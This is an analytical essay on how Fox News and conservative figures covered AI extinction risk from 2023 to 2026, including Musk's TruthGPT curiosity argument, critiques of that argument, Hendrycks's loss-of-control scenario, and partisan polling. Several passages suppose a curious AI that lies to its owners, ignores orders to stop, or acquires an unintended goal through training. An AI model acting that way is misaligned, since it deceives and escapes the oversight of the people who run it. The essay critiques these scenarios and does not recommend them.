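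When Musk argued for protecting humanity, Page called him a "specist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me," Musk told Carlson, according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*. "But what are you?" Musk called this the last straw. Google had already bought the laboratory DeepMind, and Musk estimated that the two employed about three-quarters of the world's AI talent. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google.

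This is Musk's recollection of private conversations, though he said others were present for the insult, and he gave CNBC much the same account a month later. His claim to Carlson that Microsoft had a very strong say in OpenAI, if not outright control, was more disputed. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had already rejected a similar charge in March, telling an interviewer that OpenAI was independent and that Microsoft did not even have a board seat.

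The insult "speciesist" gave viewers an easier way into the subject than the singularity did, because they could side with humanity against a man who wanted to build a god without estimating any probabilities. *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023), a column in the British online magazine Spiked, thanked Musk for standing up for human beings at a time of "anti-civilisational self-loathing".

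### Political bias as a danger to civilisation

Musk also complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct". Many conservatives already thought so and had been sharing examples of the chatbot refusing to argue one side of disputes about climate change or gender identity. In one popular case, The Washington Times (2023) reported, it would not utter a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation.

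Musk linked this complaint to his fear for civilisation. He said that political correctness is another way of saying untruthful things, that a company training an AI to be politically correct is therefore training it to lie, and that training AI to deceive is a path to "AI dystopia".

This is partly right, because developers who want to control a powerful system need truthful answers from it, above all about what it is doing. Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'*, asked Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, about the interview. Marcus agreed that unreliable AI was a safety risk but thought it a mistake to tie the problem to political correctness, saying, "You have to separate the truth from the politics". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was harsher about Musk, saying, "I think what he means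 by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

The argument is weak where it moves from political correctness to lying. A chatbot that declines to repeat a slur has not deceived anyone. It may be prim or slanted, and it is fair to object to a slanted chatbot with millions of users, but slant is a different fault from hiding its intentions from the people who run it. Removing the bias would also leave the larger danger in place, because an AI that treated Republicans and Democrats fairly could still kill everyone.

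On *Fox & Friends* on the Monday morning, Carlson told viewers that Musk thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons. According to Fox News, Carlson then said the "deeper problem" was that AI would control people's understanding of reality, and do so dishonestly, not simply that it would "become autonomous and turn us all into slaves." He said somebody could program it to lie for political effect, which he called an attack on democracy.

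Fox's headlines were less consistent. One paired TruthGPT with "civilizational destruction", another announced growing concern about AI bias, and Halon's was about elections and oversight. Fox's main report on the Monday described ChatGPT's makers as "progressive programmers" in its second paragraph and did not mention the warning of civilisational destruction until near the end. It also said Musk had explained that left-wing experts train chatbots to lie, but the remarks it quoted from him do not mention anyone's politics.

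Outlets that disliked Musk's politics also seized on his complaint about bias. SFist (2023), a San Francisco news site, described his plan as an AI that would be "allowed to be racist, or something". Combining the two complaints gave Carlson's audience a familiar reason to care about AI, but it also let Musk's opponents dismiss him on familiar grounds.

### The TruthGPT argument

Musk's remedy was to build an AI of his own. He called it TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe, and he thought it might be the best path to safety. Such an AI, he said, would be unlikely to "annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". Laid out in full, the reasoning is roughly this:

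- Developers can build an AI that wants, above all, to understand the universe.
- An AI that wants to understand the universe will find human beings interesting.
- An AI that finds human beings interesting will not annihilate them.

Musk again used chimpanzees to argue that an AI interested in humanity would be unlikely to destroy it, since people could exterminate chimpanzees and have chosen not to. The example was unfortunate, because he had cited the apes as a warning in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said there that humans had pushed other primates "into a very small habitat" after becoming much smarter than them. Chimpanzees have survived human curiosity, but people have also cleared their forests, caged them and experimented on them.

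The fullest reply to the argument is Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2023, after Musk had restated the plan as making an AI "maximally curious". Alexander pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely benefit. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. It might also get bored. Alexander noted that scientists have raised colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

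A defender of Musk could answer that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose its source of new facts about humanity. That motive would not secure the good future Musk wanted for humans, because it only gives the AI a reason to keep some people in whatever condition yields the most facts, and only until it has a better use for the resources.

It isn't obvious that people would interest a superhuman AI. Musk argued in July 2023 that humanity is more interesting than its absence, and Earth more interesting than Mars. But a superhuman AI could also compare people with anything else it might make from the same matter. Alexander observed that random noise is more complex than a human being on some mathematical definitions of complexity, so an AI drawn to complexity in that sense might prefer the noise.

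The premise that developers can build such an AI is just as doubtful. They now shape an AI's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward some actions and penalise others. If they reward everything that looks curious, the AI might discover Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have acquired the curiosity they wanted, or a goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be much easier if the solar system were empty. Both would produce the same behaviour during training, so the developers couldn't tell which one the AI had acquired.

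Alexander conceded that every AI company faces this difficulty. His specific objection to Musk's approach was that an AI that obeys only its own curiosity has no reason to listen if its owner tells it to stop, as an obedient AI would. He therefore preferred to work on AIs that follow orders, and to leave the choice of grander goals until later. He was otherwise sympathetic to Musk, who wanted to avoid an explicit moral code because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and he shared Musk's discomfort with that.

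Musk also used "truth-seeking" to mean both candour, which conservatives found lacking in ChatGPT, and a desire to find things out. Curiosity does not guarantee candour, since a very curious AI might lie to its owners to get a larger laboratory. So even if Musk was right that a curious machine would be safe, that was no reason to think a less politically correct chatbot would be safer than ChatGPT.

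Musk's company, xAI, later instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares treat the episode as confirmation that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The episode is decent evidence that asking a chatbot for well-founded frankness may produce something else. But xAI was instructing a chatbot, not trying to train a lasting goal into a superhuman system, so the episode cannot settle what such a system would want.

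Musk has kept the argument and extended it. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humanity were three separate aims. Musk replied that the first includes the others, because understanding needs intelligence and a curious mind would want to see where humanity goes. He also said he did not think humans would be in control of something "vastly more intelligent than humans", and that the best they could do was give it the right values. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that leaving people alone is unlikely to be the best way to get interesting results out of the universe, and that it is easiest to find out where humanity will go if it goes nowhere. Musk did not address either point in his reply to Patel.

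### Warning and investing

Journalists noticed at once that Musk was warning about a technology he was paying to develop. In *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*, Duffy and Maruf pointed to Tesla's dependence on AI, his part in founding OpenAI and his plans for a new company. According to the Associated Press, he had formed that company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March. He also signed the pause letter, which was released twenty days later.

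Musk said he was starting his own AI project because the leading developers, Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with DeepMind, could not be trusted and the world needed a third option, though he admitted he was starting late. In July 2023 he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

A person can hold this position honestly. If others will build a dangerous machine anyway, someone who believes he would build it more safely has a reason to join in. The position also suited Musk's business. X.AI had no model to rival GPT-4, so a halt to building anything stronger would have done it little harm while holding back the companies it needed to catch. But Musk had been warning about AI for years, and said he had used his only one-to-one meeting with President Obama to ask for regulation, which counts against the idea that he invented the danger for commercial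 advantage.

Musk's own story about OpenAI is a better reason to doubt his proposal on Fox to start another laboratory because he distrusted the people in the lead. He had founded OpenAI for the same reason. By his account, he took his "eye off the ball", OpenAI became a profit-seeking ally of Microsoft, and he could no longer tell whether it was doing good.

Musk's company released TruthGPT under the name Grok to a group of testers in November 2023, and he boasted that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, according to GZERO Media. The same week, he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would mainly be a force for good but could be "the most destructive force in history".

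Musk later sounded more resigned. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Fortune (2025) reported. By early 2026 the members of xAI's safety team had left. According to TheZvi's summary, Musk responded that such teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. In July 2026 he suggested that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort, whereas in 2023 he had wanted a government agency from the start.

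### The audience and Carlson's exit

The second part of the interview averaged 3.223 million viewers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson’s final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games* (2023). It was the most-watched edition of Carlson's programme that week, and only basketball play-offs drew more viewers in prime time on cable. The audience was about the usual size for the programme, which had averaged 3.3 million viewers in March.

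The Musk interview aired near the end of the programme's run. Carlson's final edition went out on Friday 21 April, and Fox announced his departure the following Monday without giving a reason. People familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the decision came from Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company. It came less than a week after Fox settled the Dominion lawsuit, and nothing in the coverage connects it with AI. *Fox ratings tumble in Tucker Carlson slot after his firing* (Bauder, 2023) reported that within days a substitute host was drawing 1.33 million viewers in the same slot.

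Carlson, who had left Fox, had been interested in AI for longer than most hosts. He had earlier interviewed James Barrat, who wrote a book on AI and the end of the human era, and suggested to him that AI could get out of control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Humans must create ‘friendly’ machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says*. On 9 May, Carlson announced that he was moving his show to Twitter, which Musk owned, and called it the last big platform that allowed free speech.

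Carlson interviewed Musk again in October 2024, and they discussed the dangers of AI again, along with what Musk calls the "woke mind virus", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Talks AI, Woke Mind Virus, Starlink*. In September 2025, Carlson interviewed Altman and began by asking whether ChatGPT was alive, since it seemed to reason and to reach conclusions that nobody had programmed into it. Altman said no, because such systems do nothing until somebody asks, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

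## Fox News on the extinction statement, and what viewers thought

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and organiser of the extinction statement, told Fox News that week how AI might kill everyone, which the statement had not explained. In *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he blamed an arms race between companies and countries to build ever more powerful systems, and said "we don't know how to completely control them or understand them".

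### The interview with Hendrycks

Hendrycks described a more gradual danger than Yudkowsky, who had warned of a superhuman AI that people could not stop. Hendrycks expected AIs to gain influence in society because they are so good at automating things. Competing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would eventually run many of society's operations, and "we might lose control of that process". People might then become "like a second-class species or go the way of the Neanderthals".

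A newcomer can picture this scenario more easily than the danger in the *Time* op-ed, because a company that refuses to automate may already lose to one that does. The scenario also doesn't require anyone to build a hostile machine. But the last step of the argument is weak, because a second-class species is still alive, and Hendrycks did not explain what would decide whether humans became one or died out like the Neanderthals.

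He also compared the race to the nuclear arms race, which he said had brought the world to the brink of catastrophe. The incentives are similar, since each rival feels obliged to keep up even if all of them would be safer going slowly. Hendrycks said the leading developers had no incentive to slow down, and he hoped the statement would start a conversation that led to "international agreements or regulation". Such agreements would be harder to verify than nuclear ones, because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they could judge what a computer program can do.

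Fox's headline called Hendrycks a "tech executive" and the article referred to his "firm", although its opening sentence correctly described the centre as a nonprofit. The mistake was small but unfortunate, because critics were already complaining that the warning came from people with something to sell.

On 31 May, *America's Newsroom* ran a segment on the subject, which the Center for AI Safety's press page lists as Cohen (2023), *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*. The programme had averaged about half as many viewers that winter as Carlson's interview with Musk drew.

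### Kirby and Biden

Jean-Pierre avoided the word "extinction" on 30 May. The next day a reporter told Kirby that experts were warning of human extinction, and asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. According to Rev's transcript of the briefing, Kirby spoke of both "promise" and "peril", recalled Biden's recent meeting with technology executives, and said the president wanted a strong partnership between government and industry. He finished, "So yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

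Kirby's "yes" was more than Jean-Pierre had offered in two briefings. But it is unclear what "this" referred to, since everything he had said up to then was about AI in general. He had also been answering questions for about forty minutes, mostly about Ukraine, China and other foreign affairs, and may have just given a safe answer.

On 1 June Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy in Colorado that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office. He said some of them were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". This fairly describes superhuman AI, and it went well beyond his "Could be" in April. Biden said "we've got a lot to deal with", but not whether he shared the worry or what might happen to people if AI did overtake them.

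Fox relayed both men's remarks in a sober report by Musto (2023), *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*, which also quoted the extinction statement. Musto wrote that the "risk of dangers from the tech" had come up at Kirby's briefing, but did not mention that the reporter had asked about extinction. Readers therefore saw the warning and the official reply, but had to guess that the reply was a response to the warning.

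### The charge of marketing

Two technology writers suggested that AI executives might benefit from warning about their own products. In March, the columnist Brian Merchant had written that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited his argument and reported Alex Kantrowitz's speculation that the publicity might be linked to executives' calls for new rules. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then taken part when legislators wrote it. Kantrowitz also called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque, and the centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about it.

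*Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), in The Atlantic, pointed out that the statement came after executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had spent several weeks touring capitals to ask for limited regulation. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested the statement might be "more of the same hype".

These suspicions fit Altman much better than they fit Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, or Bengio, a university professor. The advertising theory also makes the odd assumption that customers and investors will believe in the product's power but discount its danger. The theory about regulation is harder to dismiss, because the executives were asking for rules, and large companies can often afford rules that would put a small rival out of business. But a self-interested person can still say something true, so the objection justifies giving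 a chief executive's signature less weight without weakening the arguments for the danger.

Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence for extinction in particular, since the Los Angeles Times quoted him worrying about "bad actors" misusing AI.

Neither Fox's article on Hendrycks nor Musto's report included the objection or the reply. Fox mentioned that Altman had asked Congress for regulation but did not suggest that he might gain from it. This is a little surprising, because Carlson and Fox's website had been quick to distrust OpenAI over political bias six weeks earlier.

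### Republicans and Democrats in 2023

Republicans watch Fox far more than Democrats do, so if its coverage had a large effect, we might expect them to hold unusual views about AI. The best early test is Ipsos' *2024 Primary, Debt Ceiling & Issues Survey* (2023), conducted for Reuters. Ipsos interviewed 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May, after Carlson's interview with Musk and before the extinction statement, and asked how much they agreed with four claims about AI.

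| Share agreeing, May 2023 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people cannot ultimately control | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 52% | 49% | 58% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects may risk the future of humankind | 61% | 59% | 67% |
| Companies that replace workers with AI should pay a penalty | 62% | 70% | 57% |

The gap between Trump's and Biden's 2020 voters was slightly wider. Daily Maverick (2023), which carried the Reuters story, reported that 70 per cent of Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humanity. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* added that evangelical Christians were more worried than others.

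Republicans were somewhat more afraid of AI than Democrats, and with samples this large the difference is probably real. But it was small for American politics. In the same survey, 83 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats were concerned about a possible surge in immigration, a gap of 29 points, compared with 8 points on AI and the future of humankind.

Ipsos asked whether the effects of AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". Because the statement contains both "could" and "may", even a person who thought the chance very small could agree. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The 61 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that a majority expected catastrophe. Only 26 per cent of all respondents, and 29 per cent of Republicans, agreed strongly.

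The last row of the table differs from the others. Republicans were more alarmed by AI but less willing to penalise companies for using it, and Fox's own polling found a similar reluctance about government. Fox's pollsters telephoned 1,004 registered voters between 21 and 24 April, the days between Carlson's last programme and the announcement that he was leaving. Fox News' *More see bad than good in AI* (2023) reported that voters were 8 points more likely to call AI bad for society than good, though people familiar with the technology leaned the other way. The pollster Daron Shaw said Americans were "unsure what to think of" AI.

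Fox News reported that 82 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of Republicans thought it at least somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI. Only 31 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Trump's voters had at least some confidence that it could do so properly, compared with 50 per cent of Democrats. None of these questions concerned extinction, so the answers are better evidence of what Republicans thought of Washington under Biden than of what they thought of Musk or Yudkowsky.

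Musk had gone on Carlson's programme to ask for a new federal agency. Earlier that year Monmouth University (2023) had found that 70 per cent of Democrats but only 36 per cent of Republicans wanted one. He was therefore warning Carlson's viewers of a danger that many of them took seriously, but proposing a remedy that most Republicans did not support. Fox's question about regulation drew far more Republican support than Monmouth's, perhaps because "somewhat important" is easy to agree to, and perhaps because GPT-4 had come out between the two polls.

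### Did conservative media cover AI differently?

A poll by party cannot show what people had been watching or reading. In *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023) measured the tone of 7,840 articles on AI and found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning outlets than in conservative-leaning ones. They used a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a third factor accounts for a difference, and concluded that the gap came from the liberal outlets' greater concern about AI magnifying social biases. Coverage also turned more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, which fits that explanation.

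The finding and the Reuters/Ipsos result are about different things, though they look like opposites. The articles date from May 2019 to May 2021, before ChatGPT, according to Youth Ki Awaaz (2023), an Indian website. It gives the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* as examples of the liberal outlets studied, and the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post* as examples of the conservative ones. Articles could express strong worry about biased hiring software without mentioning extinction. A study of newspaper articles also can't reveal much about a television channel whose hosts talk for an hour at a time.

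Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examines the discussion of AI risk on Fox and considers the channel central to forming opinion about the government's AI policy. The complaint in the title is close to the one Musk and Carlson made in 2023.

### Conservative voices in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Fox's Howard Kurtz was still treating extinction warnings as something of a novelty. Kurtz (2025) set out in *Apocalypse Now?* to explain why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". He quoted a *New York Times* column in which Bengio feared that an AI would engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity, and a *Washington Post* article reporting that some industry leaders put the chance of such a catastrophe at 25 per cent. Kurtz joked that this left a three-in-four chance of survival. Eric Oliver of the University of Chicago, who wrote the *Post* article, admitted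 that the data behind these estimates "remains mysterious".

The alarm was not sudden, since Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Fox had reported on both documents two and a half years earlier. Like Doocy in the briefing room, Kurtz jokes about the claim without rejecting it. By the end of the column, he compares AI to Frankenstein's monster and finds it strange that AI's makers had not built in better safety measures.

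Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, had made a much more earnest attempt the month before. He told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligent AI could exterminate humanity and that governments should shut down its development worldwide. But Miller had noticed that many people are oddly unmoved by extinction. He spent most of his talk on what such an AI would do to education, work, marriage and religion if everyone survived, and he likened AIs to immigrants who would take American jobs and never assimilate.

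Musk used the same method when he tied the end of civilisation to political correctness, and it has the same drawback here. A listener who fears AI because it will teach children the wrong values may be satisfied with an AI that teaches the right ones. Miller did anticipate a similar hope, that an American superintelligence would be safer than a Chinese one, and argued that either would ruin everything.

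In September 2026 Megyn Kelly, a former Fox host, interviewed Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn about AI. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, on Kelly's website, repeats the critics' charge, which Fox had left out in 2023, that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and win favourable rules. It also quotes Coxon's reply, "This is not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes the reply more credible than it would be from Altman. But Coxon also faced suspicion that he had political motives, and Kelly asked him about a possible connection with legislation proposed by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator.

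President Trump also shifted his position slightly. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He did not say that he now thought extinction possible, and he may have accepted guardrails for other reasons. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither his administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

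### How the parties changed places

By then Democrats had become more frightened of AI than Republicans. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

Other surveys help show when the change happened. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the parties were about equally concerned in June 2025, at 50 and 51 per cent, after several years in which Republicans had been more concerned. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were worried that technology of any kind could end the human race. That September, about three-quarters of Democrats but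 only half of Republicans in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults thought AI was moving too quickly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The gap between the parties depends heavily on whether people are asked if AI poses any risk or how serious the risk is. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference, with about 85 per cent in each party perceiving at least some risk to society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks "very serious".

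The obvious explanation is that a Republican president was championing the technology. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports a Fox poll in April in which 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, rising to 57 per cent among those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, while 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. But these polls report answers by party or ideology, not by news source. The results would look the same whether Republicans took their views from Trump, from Fox or from using chatbots at work. To find out what Fox contributed, a pollster would have to question the same viewers before and after they watched its coverage, and compare them with similar people who did not watch it.

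In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rushing ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most people in both parties agreed. Opinion was more divided on the international agreements that Hendrycks had asked for on Fox. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

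Few voters of either party considered AI a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of those who thought extinction likely but did not name AI may have used "likely" loosely, and others may have thought they could do nothing about it. In Fox's March 2026 poll, 66 per cent of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, up from 56 per cent in 2023, but more were worried about petrol prices.
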